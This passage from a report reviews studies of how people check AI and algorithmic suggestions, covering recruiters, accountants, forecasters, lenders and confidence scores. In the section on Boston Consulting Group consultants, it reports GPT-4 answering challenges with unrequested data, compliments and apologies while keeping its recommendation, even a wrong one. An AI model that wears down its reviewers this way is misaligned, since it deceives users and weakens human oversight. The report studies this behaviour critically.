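The workload figures are just as hard to interpret. Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients per week than those who didn't. If both groups worked the same hours, each client of an AI user got about a third less of the accountant's time. But extensive users spent about 3.5 fewer hours per week on data entry, and AI users spent more time on quality assurance and talking to clients. So some of the time they saved went into checking, though they also had more clients' books to check.

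The firms also chose whether to use the software, and those that did may already have been faster and better organised. Choi and Xie (2024) first registered the project as a randomised trial, which would have avoided this problem. Their later registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), relies on the software company's data and adds a separate experiment to address the self-selection. The plan was to recruit about 300 accountants. Of these, 50 would do accounting tasks with AI and 50 without it, assigned by coin flip, and the other 200 would answer a survey.

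In a pilot of this experiment, accountants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without. This is better evidence than the comparison of firms, because the pilot assigned the AI at random and measured accuracy. But it doesn't show whether the accountants caught the software's mistakes, because people who accept every suggestion also improve if the software is more accurate than they are.

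### Recruiters with a better and a worse algorithm

An older experiment measured effort more directly. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out the candidates with strong mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

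One group of recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and were told how accurate theirs were. The recommendations came from prediction algorithms, not language models, and the near-perfect version gave the true answer. Everyone judged four applications alone, then eight more with their assigned help, if any, and learned after each one whether they were right. The results come from the last 32 applications, for which they got no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

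| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score including confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

The experiment is well known for showing that better AI made people lazier and their decisions worse. Its evidence on effort is stronger than its evidence on decisions. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% algorithm, a difference very unlikely to be chance. However, recruiters with the better algorithm spent about as long as those with no AI, so it seems that the worse algorithm made people look longer and the better one hardly changed their habits. The number of sections recruiters opened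 in each application didn't differ reliably.

The evidence for worse decisions is weak, since the gap between 75.4% and 74.4% is well within chance. The gap is clearer only in the score that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence (p of about 0.05). People with the better algorithm did not do worse than people with no AI on either measure, though Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that they did. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the instructions for the two algorithms differed by only a few words and a percentage. He thinks the difference in time is more likely to replicate. He also notes that the better algorithm would have scored 85% alone, so the recruiters who used it lost more than 10 points by overruling it.

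The averages allow a rough estimate of how well the recruiters told right recommendations from wrong ones. Out of every 100 recommendations, the 85% algorithm got 15 wrong, and recruiters overruled 26. For 74.4% of their final decisions to be correct, they must have been right to overrule about 8 of those 26. They therefore caught about 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 22% of the right ones. With the 75% algorithm, recruiters overruled 47 out of 100 recommendations and were right to do so in about half of those cases, so they caught about 95% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 31% of the right ones.

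These estimates assume that the algorithms were exactly as accurate on the last 32 applications as the instructions stated, and small changes in the averages would lower the 95% considerably. Even so, recruiters with the worse algorithm appear to have been much better at spotting its mistakes. Their extra effort may be the reason, but the two algorithms made different mistakes. The worse algorithm's mistakes were probably more obvious, and a recruiter who ignored the algorithm would have avoided many of them anyway.

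Experience mainly made the recruiters more independent. Compared with similar recruiters without AI, those who said they had considerable recruiting experience gained 3.1 percentage points from the 75% algorithm, while the others gained 0.4. With near-perfect recommendations, the experienced group gained less than the others (10.9 points against 16.8). Recruiters who had used AI advice in hiring before also gained more than others from the worst algorithm (4.6 points against 1.9) and less from the best (7.9 against 14.3).

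Dell'Acqua concludes that experts depart from the AI's advice more often and add more when they do. The figures fit the first claim but are weaker evidence for the second, because a general readiness to overrule the AI would also help with a poor algorithm and do harm with a good one. The experienced recruiters also had little relevant expertise to add, since years of hiring don't help much in guessing someone's maths score. Without AI, they were right 73.2% of the time and the others 69.9%. The groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance.

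In accounts payable, a clerk's experience is directly relevant to the decision. But an experienced clerk's confidence could lead to mistakes if she overrules a very accurate agent by instinct.

### When checking is worth the reviewer's time

Dell'Acqua explains the loss of effort with a simple model. A reviewer can accept the AI's answer or pay a cost, C, to check it. A correct decision is worth 1 to the reviewer, and a check always reveals the right answer. If p is the probability that the AI is wrong in a given case, checking pays when:

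p > C

Suppose that C is 0.1 and that every invoice looks equally likely to be wrong. If the agent gets 20% of its matches wrong, the clerk checks them all and no errors get through. If a new version gets only 5% wrong, checking is no longer worth the effort, so she stops and all of those errors get through. The better agent produces worse results, even though the clerk acted sensibly both times. If the error rate then falls to 0.5%, the results improve again without any checking. Dell'Acqua proves a more general version of this pattern, in which the AI is surer about some cases than others. Combined accuracy is perfect when the AI is either useless or perfect, and lower in between.

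The assumption that a check always works is unrealistic, as Dell’Acqua acknowledges. The programmers who looked for silent errors fixed only 39% of them, though nearly all had done some checking. If a check finds only a share s of the errors, and if it never leads to a false rejection, the condition becomes:

s × p > C

With the same cost of 0.1, checking is worthwhile for a reviewer who finds 39% of errors only when the agent is wrong more than 26% of the time. For a reviewer who finds 80% of errors, the threshold is 12.5%. Knowledge and effort are therefore hard to separate in practice. A clerk who wouldn't recognise that an order is for the wrong plant has little reason to open it, and a manager could easily mistake her lack of knowledge for laziness.

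In this model, reviewers weigh the effort of checking against the benefit to themselves. An invoice charged to the wrong plant may matter a lot to the company, but the clerk has to do the checking and may never hear about the error. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study had more reason to check, because they earned a bonus for being right.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Even reviewers who know their field and make an effort can be misled if they check an answer by questioning the AI that produced it. Steven Randazzo and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied this in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*. Consultants from Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) reports that the researchers logged every exchange, 4,339 prompts in all, and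 classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. It gives the number of consultants as 72, while *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244. The 72 appear to be those who tried to validate the model's answers.

To validate an answer, the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify it, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed. GPT-4 usually responded first with more statistics supporting the same recommendation. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of data and analysis that nobody had requested. If a consultant persisted, GPT-4 added apologies, compliments and assurances of effort, such as "You are correct in your assessment", but kept the same conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly language. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

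One of them, Hila Lifshitz, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That goes too far, because the model's replies alone can't show how many consultants gave up a correct objection, and many approval steps don't involve a conversation. Downes (2026) also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may not have had a single correct answer. If several recommendations were reasonable, the model wasn't necessarily misleading anyone by keeping to its own, although Walsh reports that it did this even when its recommendation was wrong.

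The study is still a good reason not to treat an agent's reply as a check. If an agent has picked the wrong plant's order and a clerk questions it, the agent can truthfully answer that all the figures agree, so the clerk still has to look at the goods receipt. The researchers also advise people to check facts outside the chat.

Newer models are more persuasive than GPT-4 was, at least when researchers instruct them to persuade. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with people including champion debaters and professional canvassers, in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI was reliably more persuasive, mainly because it could produce more information faster. After coaching, the human experts were as persuasive as an AI limited to human speed and message length. Those conversations were about politics and charity, and Tadepalli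 (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that such results have not carried over outside the studies. An accounting agent also isn't instructed to persuade. But the volume of its replies could still be a problem, because a reviewer who asks one question and gets four tables back has more to check than before.

People may also drop an objection sooner when dealing with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people see little point in trying to change an AI's position because they regard it as fixed. A clerk might drop a justified doubt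 for the same reason, although she can check the receipt, and the participants had no document that could settle their question.

Experience with a model can make people more resistant to bad advice. In a quiz experiment, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people followed a deceptive model less as the questions went on, but kept following a truthful one. A reviewer has a harder job, because she has to tell one agent's right answers from its wrong ones. If the agent is right 19 times out of 20, she mostly learns from experience that accepting is safe. This may be why experience with AI agents didn't measurably help the programmers who looked for silent errors.

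### Whether reviewers keep their skills

The senior accountants who stepped in when confidence scores were low presumably learned to classify transactions before software did it for them. It is an open question whether people who start their careers with the software will learn to classify transactions themselves.

Reviewing can get worse for three reasons that look alike from outside. A skilled clerk may lose a skill because she no longer practises it, as Bainbridge expected of process operators. A new clerk may never acquire it. Or a clerk may have the skill but not bother to use it. A company can deal with the last problem by changing the clerk's workload or incentives, but the first two require practice or teaching.

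Mollick's book describes the recruiters with the better algorithm in Dell'Acqua's experiment as having become less skilled in their own judgement, and the HBS AI Institute, looking back at the study in 2026, asks whether a near-perfect AI slowly erodes the skills and attention that oversight needs. The experiment can't show whether this happens, because it lasted about an hour and the recruiters worked without AI only on their first four applications. To detect a loss of skill, Dell'Acqua would have had to take the AI away again at the end and compare these recruiters with the group that never had it. The algorithms' effects on accuracy were also almost the same in the first and second halves of the main task, so there is no sign of a decline even while the recruiters were using them.

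In accounting, the worry is mostly that juniors won't learn enough to review suggestions well. Someone who codes a client's transactions by hand for a year learns what the client buys, which accounts it uses and what a normal month looks like. A reviewer needs this knowledge to replace a doubtful suggestion with a better one. If juniors acquire it mainly through routine work, software that takes over that work also removes the training they need to review its suggestions.

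But routine work may not be the main source of that knowledge. The University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively* describes early findings from a research project, which suggest that accountants develop professional judgement through contact with clients, fieldwork and mentoring. If so, less data entry would do little harm. It might even help, since the AI users in Choi and Xie's study spent more time communicating with clients. The effect on juniors would depend largely on whether they also get some of that time with clients or only approve suggestions.

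A company can test this itself before researchers settle it. It could ask Karin to match twenty invoices a month without the agent, including a few for which both plants have an open order, and compare the results over a year. If she got worse, she would be losing the skill. If she reliably chose the right plant by hand but kept approving the agent's wrong matches, she would still have the knowledge, and her manager would need to find out why she wasn't using it.

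## Rejecting suggestions that were right

A reviewer who knows the business well can also trust that knowledge too much. If Karin rejects a correct match because something about it looks odd, the supplier gets paid late, the company may lose a discount for prompt payment, and somebody has to redo work that was already right. This mistake usually costs less than charging a payment to the wrong plant, but reviewers have far more chances to make it.

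False rejections are also harder to discover than wrong approvals. A wrong payment stays in the ledger, where somebody may find it, but if a lender turns down a good customer, nobody learns that the customer would have repaid the loan. To measure the damage, a company has to carry out some of the suggestions its staff rejected and see what happens, which few companies want to do.

Much of the evidence therefore comes from a few studies of older software. Long before language models, programs proposed sales forecasts, stock lists and credit limits, which staff could override with their own decisions. These programs couldn't carry out a series of steps as an agent does, but staff faced much the same choice as people who review an agent's suggestions.

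### What makes an override worthwhile

An override can improve on a suggestion only if the reviewer has something the system lacks, which is sometimes just common sense. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook that automated pricing listed at $23 million, and thousands of products that went on sale for a penny, costing many small sellers up to £100,000. Anyone who looked at those prices would have stopped them. Partly for this reason, companies still have people check prices. At the online retailer Zalando, according to Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, algorithms price the vast majority of products, but managers monitor the prices and can override them.

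Most of the doubtful suggestions are less absurd, and the reviewer needs a relevant fact to improve on them. For example, a planner may know from a phone call that a customer's factory will close for two weeks in August, which the sales history doesn't show.

It isn't enough to have such facts about some of the suggestions. If q is the share of a reviewer's overrides that are right, the average value of an override is:

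q × gain from a right override − (1 − q) × loss from a wrong one

Suppose a planner has inside knowledge about 10 of 100 proposed orders, and overriding each of those saves €500. If she changes only those ten, the company gains €5,000. If she also changes 40 others on a hunch and loses €150 on each, the company ends up €1,000 worse off than if she had accepted everything, even though her knowledge about the first ten is just as good.

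### Forecasts that planners adjusted

Overrides are easiest to study in demand forecasting, because the company eventually learns what it sold and can compare that with the software's forecast and the planner's. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, made this comparison for more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. The software forecast demand from past sales, and planners then adjusted the figure for exceptional circumstances, such as a promotion.

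*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reported that planners at the same companies adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer, so these circumstances can't have been very exceptional. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Planners were also much more likely to improve a forecast by lowering it than by raising it. Upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction, which Fildes and colleagues took as a sign of general optimism.

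The difference between large and small adjustments fits the idea that overrides need information the software lacks to improve a forecast. A planner who cuts a forecast by half probably has a specific reason, such as a lost customer. A planner who raises it by 3% may be reacting to a random movement in last month's sales that the software correctly ignored. Fildes and Goodwin ask whether accuracy would suffer if planners made half as many adjustments. Accuracy would probably improve if they dropped the small ones.

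*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a larger analysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, is less favourable to the planners. It found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. A planner who believes that most of her changes help is therefore probably wrong about nearly half of her products. Adjusting could still be worthwhile overall, because a few large improvements could outweigh many small losses.

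### Car parts that buyers wanted to keep

A retailer of replacement car parts tested its buyers' overrides in an experiment. Its software suggested dropping parts that sold too poorly to deserve shelf space, but the buyers rejected more than half of these suggestions. The company wanted to know whether the buyers had information the software lacked or were just being proud, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). For 12 months, it randomly chose stores in which to follow or ignore the buyers' overrides, across more than 30,000 products.

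Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* that merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. For products new to the market, however, overrides increased profitability, by more than 23% according to George Mason University. The overall effect was negative because the great majority of parts were for established or declining products, for which the software had a long sales history.

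Kesavan and Kushwaha found a likely reason in interviews. While a new car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, so an independent retailer has almost no sales from which to predict demand. But the retailer and the dealers buy from the same manufacturers, so the retailer's buyers could ask their contacts at the manufacturers which parts were selling, information the software didn't have.

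The buyers therefore had valuable information, but they overrode the software far more often than that information justified. Perhaps they couldn't tell from experience which overrides were right. A part that sits on a shelf for a year does no visible harm, and if somebody then buys it, the buyer who kept it seems to have been right. The company could see what it would have earned by using the space for something else only in the stores that ignored the overrides.

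### Lenders with a slider

Suppliers that deliver goods before they are paid are lending to their customers. They can use a platform called Credit2B, whose model scores each customer's credit risk and recommends a credit limit. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 of these suppliers, who together had close to 500,000 customers. The researchers randomly gave half of the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit, and asked them to base any changes on their "expertise and private information".

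Suppliers with the slider made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and they didn't lend more overall. Over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more among these suppliers than among those without the slider.

The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no reliable difference for listed companies or for private companies that used social media. This fits the private information explanation well, because a model can learn little about a company that publishes nothing, but the company's supplier may speak to it every week. One supplier had recorded a customer's message promising to pay in the end because "you were cool enough to give us 45 day terms".

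Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider made payment worse. Judged only by credit risk, these overrides were mistakes. But total orders grew by 68% more among suppliers with the slider, so these suppliers may have accepted some late payers to win business. The order figures cover all of each supplier's customers, so they don't prove that the risky customers placed the extra orders. Still, a reviewer can be right to reject a suggestion that is correct by the system's own measure if the company also cares about something the system wasn't built to predict. The published version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), also reports lower credit risk and more orders.

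Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommendation, so this experiment compares suppliers who had more freedom to override it with suppliers who had less. Before the experiment, the credit that suppliers gave differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. Two months is also a short time to judge a lending decision, and a "default" here could be a bill only a few days overdue.

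### Loan officers who changed the AI's terms

A more recent study of lending shows that overrides depend on more than information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 18,500 loans that a Chinese lender made to small businesses in 2024. From 2021 to mid-2023, the lender let an AI model decide alone. After regulators capped interest rates, the model refused so many applicants that business suffered, and the lender put people back in charge. The model now recommends whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

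On average, the officers' terms earned less than the AI's would have, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers did better than the AI in 52% of cases, but their worst decisions lost much more than their best ones gained. The table shows how much an officer's contribution to profit differed with each circumstance, as a percentage of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution |
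|---|---|
| The borrower's family would support the business | +0.9 |
| The officer recorded an explanation for a lawsuit | +0.6 |
| The officer wrote long comments | +0.5 |
| A client or acquaintance had referred the borrower | +0.2 |
| The officer decided in the last working hour on a Friday | −0.6 |
| The officer was behind colleagues in the number of approvals | −0.7 |
| The officer and the borrower came from the same hometown | −1.1 |

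The circumstances at the top involve facts the model didn't have. For example, one officer noted that an applicant with a pending court case was the plaintiff. The circumstances at the bottom have nothing to do with whether the borrower will repay. The lender had even put up a large screen that showed officers each other's approvals in real time. Officers also added less when a borrower had several other loans or worked in an industry they didn't know, and slightly less at busy hours and just before dinner.

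These are correlations, and the AI's side of the comparison is hypothetical. Chen and colleagues assumed that each borrower would have repaid just as reliably on the AI's terms, which usually meant a smaller loan at a higher rate. For 61% of the loans, the AI had recommended not lending at all, so the comparison shows little about whether the officers were right to approve them. It also leaves out every applicant an officer refused, including any whom the AI had rightly recommended for a loan. The study is stronger evidence about what improves or worsens an officer's changes than about whether the lender needs officers.

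The effect of complicated cases also appeared in *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending. An algorithm that approved loans on its own earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The two performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters did much worse on risky and complex ones, while the algorithm's results stayed fairly stable. This runs against the common intuition that people should overrule the system when a case is difficult. A complicated case gives a reviewer more chances to make a mistake, which is a reason for caution about overriding unless she also has information about the case that the system lacks.

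Loan officers still have reason to question the AI's recommendations, even if they end up accepting them. In another field experiment, which Tian Lu of Arizona State University describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically.

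### Bankers with the final say

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that most clearly isolates private information, because its reviewers had none. The researchers worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. An AI model predicted which loans would default and was right 73% of the time in tests. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk rating, and then made the final recommendation on whether to invest. They earned a bonus for being right.

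The bankers' recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Giving them the final say therefore did no clear harm or good, though with so few bankers a modest loss is possible. They departed from the AI's recommendation in 30% of cases, and for accuracy to fall by 3 points, they must have been right in about 45% of those, roughly as often as a coin toss. This is unsurprising, because they saw the same seven facts about each loan as the AI and couldn't talk to the borrower.

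The bankers' involvement mattered much more to the customers. In the second part of the experiment, 130 customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, first alone and then with advice. Some learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. Customers followed the banker's advice 15.5 percentage points more often. Even when the two sources gave identical advice, as they did for four of the loans, customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when it came from the AI alone.

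Another group received the banker's advice with no mention of AI, and followed it about as often as customers who knew the banker had used AI. Customers therefore don't seem to have reasoned that two advisers are better than one. In a follow-up online experiment, Yang and colleagues found that people felt more comfortable relying on a source that included a person, but found no evidence that they expected it to be more accurate.

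Customers with the banker's advice also had payoffs that the study estimates were 45% higher. The estimate uses logarithms, which give very low payoffs heavy weight, so the average customer didn't necessarily earn 45% more euros. The gain also depended on the advice being fairly good. Both sources were right about seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust in an unreliable AI could leave customers worse off.

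A similar effect inside a company would make an approval given without review more harmful than no approval. A plant manager might query an odd quantity in an agent's purchasing plan, but let it pass if a planner had approved the plan. If the planner hadn't reviewed it, the company would lose the manager's check without gaining one from the planner.

### Accepting less when someone is watching

People sometimes reject good suggestions because of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm they have seen make mistakes. They also do so because they worry about how accepting the suggestions looks. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers through the online job market Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". For each image, they gave their own answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch to it. Almog told them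 that the AI was right 85% of the time. Working alone, the freelancers were right about 55% of the time.

A recruitment specialist would then score the freelancers, and a better score improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. The specialist would see how many of each freelancer's final answers were correct and, for some freelancers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the freelancers knew that the specialist was instructed to judge only how accurate they would be at the same task with the same AI.

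| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which people switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Accepting every recommendation would have produced 85% correct answers. Overriding recommendations therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points when nobody could see it, and by nearly 9 when somebody could.

Being watched made the freelancers less willing to accept the AI's recommendations, but no better at telling correct ones from wrong ones. Almog took the results of the freelancers whose AI use was private and reversed 14% of their switches at random. This reduced their gain from the AI's help to 20.4 percentage points, almost exactly the 20.3 points gained by those whose AI use was visible.

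The freelancers feared seeming to lack confidence in their own judgement. At the end, each could choose a quality for the employer to praise in public feedback. Of those who expected the feedback to mention their AI use as well, 25.8% chose confidence in their judgement, compared with 11.9% of the others. Telling the freelancers that the specialist already knew about their good record didn't make them more willing to accept the AI's answers.

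Their fear was also realistic. Almog later asked some of the freelancers to rate each other, and paid them more if they ended up with an accurate partner. They still marked a colleague down slightly more for accepting three extra recommendations than for giving one extra wrong answer.

People react this way even when others' opinion of them cannot affect their pay. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did the same kind of task online for a bonus that depended only on accuracy and chance. All of them had a one- or two-minute video call at the end to hear whether they had won it. Half knew that the researcher would also use the call to compare their use of the AI with the average. This group used the AI's answers 4.5 percentage points less often and was 2.7 points less accurate.

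In both experiments the AI was much better at the task than the participants, so almost any drop in acceptance was bound to worsen their performance. Participants also gave their own answer first, so accepting the AI's meant visibly giving up theirs. A clerk who approves an invoice that the agent has already filled in has no earlier answer to give up, and may feel less embarrassed.

A company can easily create the same pressure by accident, because its approval log records every override. A manager who worries that clerks approve everything might praise those who reject the most, which gives clerks a reason to reject correct invoices too.

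### The same answers from interns and from AI

SAP describes a test of its AI assistant for consultants in *The AI that scored 95%* (2025), a sponsored article on the technology news site VentureBeat. The company says it asked five teams of consultants to check the assistant's answers to more than 1,000 business requirements. Four teams were told that junior interns had done the work, and rated it about 95% accurate. The fifth team, which knew that the answers came from AI, rejected almost all of them. When SAP asked that team to go through the answers one by one, the team also rated them about 95% accurate.

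SAP sells the assistant, and the article doesn't say how many consultants took part or how anyone established which answers were correct. With only one team in the AI group, a single sceptical team leader could account for the difference. That team may plausibly have rejected the work because of its source, and its change of mind suggests that it had first judged the batch as a whole. But if the 95% figure is right, more than 50 of the answers were wrong, and SAP doesn't mention whether any of the five teams found those errors.

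## Explanations, confidence scores and sources

SAP's fifth team of consultants changed its mind about the AI's answers only after reviewing them one by one. Software makers try to make this kind of review easier by adding an explanation, a confidence score or a source, which is a link to the document or web page the suggestion is based on.

An explanation helps a reviewer only if it makes errors easier to spot. A confidence score helps only if it is accurate and the reviewer does better than the agent on low-scoring cases. A source helps only if it contains something that would expose the error and the reviewer opens and reads it.

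### Explanations that raise acceptance

An explanation such as "Supplier, quantity and price agree" doesn't help a clerk notice that the agent has matched an invoice to the wrong plant's order, because it would be just as true of the right order. It may also make the clerk think an error is less likely. If the explanation were "Order: plant A. Goods delivered to: plant B," the clerk would see the problem in seconds.

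Explanations of any kind seemed to help people in much early research, but *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was far better at the task than the people were. In one study, people judged 51% of hotel reviews correctly on their own and 75% with explained advice from the AI, which judged 87% correctly by itself. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise their accuracy.

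Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence score did not make people more accurate. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the answer and score, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words as an explanation. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, so they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

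The exception was book reviews, where explanations improved people's results on the AI's wrong answers by about 5%. Most people working alone got these cases right, so the AI's mistakes were probably obvious, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less. But unlike most clerks, participants found out after every review whether they had been right.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026, in *Decision Support Systems*) proposes a reason why explanations can do harm. In the study, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with an AI's advice. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's estimate. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time. They argue that explanations make an AI seem more transparent,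 which leads people to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result. In their view, both beliefs then lead people to give up correct answers for wrong advice.

People who held these beliefs more strongly followed more wrong advice. But the researchers assigned only the explanations at random, and these had little measurable effect. Seeing explanations correlated at 0.105 with following wrong advice and at 0.039 with following correct advice. In a group of 200, neither figure is clearly different from zero.

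The rest of the argument relies on comparing people by their own ratings of the AI, and someone who already trusts AI may rate it as transparent, competent and responsible. The study also reports that transparency in itself protects people from wrong advice, but this effect appears only when the statistical model holds trust and responsibility constant. In the raw data, people who found the AI more transparent followed slightly more wrong advice. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence that explanations trigger it.

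### Right and wrong answers from a language model

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides clearer evidence because the researchers varied explanations and sources separately. In the study, 308 people each answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

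| What came with the answer | People agreed with correct answers | People agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with correct ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong on their own, which made the wrong answers sound more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what a reviewer needs, but people still agreed with correct answers only about 5 percentage points more often than with wrong ones.

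Explanations also made people less inclined to look further. When a wrong answer came alone, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. Reviewers often start checking by asking a question, so an explanation that satisfies them too early can prevent the check that would have found the error.

Some of the explanations contained evidence against their own answers. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Noticing the contradiction took only simple arithmetic. People still agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations. Only three questions had such contradictions, so the questions may account for part of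 the difference.

### Links that few people open

The sources in this experiment helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. People opened at least one source for only 26% of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question. People chose whether to open the links, so those who did may simply have been more careful.

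Nearly two thirds of the people who opened a source for a wrong answer still got the question wrong, although the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They may have skimmed the page or missed the passage that mattered. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people worked through similar questions on a video call and checked sources 64% of the time. People seem able to check far more often than they normally do, at least when a researcher is watching.

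Links can also reassure people who never open them. Some participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources. Kim and colleagues warn that invented or irrelevant links could therefore make things worse.

Documents in business software are usually genuine, but a reviewer's chance of catching an error depends on which ones the agent links to. A link to the wrong plant's order will seem to confirm the match, while a link to the goods receipt could expose the error. As with a trace, links to the documents the agent used will tend to leave out the one that contradicts its suggestion.

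### What a confidence score has to get right

A confidence score is well calibrated if it agrees with how often the agent is right. For example, about 80% of the matches scored at 80% should be correct. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 matches, of which 50 are wrong, and scores 800 of them at 99% and the other 200 at 79%. If the scores are well calibrated, about 8 of the 800 matches and 42 of the 200 are wrong.

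| Score on the screen | Matches | Errors if the score is well calibrated | Errors if the score is badly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 8 | 40 |
| 79% | 200 | 42 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |

With the well-calibrated score, a clerk who checks only the 200 low-scoring matches can find up to 42 of the 50 errors. With the badly calibrated score, she can find at most 10, no more than she could expect from checking 200 matches at random. She would miss the other 40, which are among matches scored as having a 1% risk of error.

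Besides being well calibrated, a confidence score has to be higher for correct suggestions than for wrong ones. If 95% of an agent's matches were correct and it gave every match a score of 95%, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the clerk wouldn't know which matches to check. Researchers measure how well a score separates correct suggestions from wrong ones with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct suggestion has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A useless score has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one 100%. In the example, the well-calibrated score has an AUROC of 84% and the badly calibrated one 50%.

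Even a good confidence score helps only if the clerk can do better than the agent on the low-scoring matches. The agent gets 158 of the 200 low-scoring matches right. If the clerk redoes all 200 and gets 180 right, the company gains 22 correct matches. If she gets only 140 right, it loses 18.

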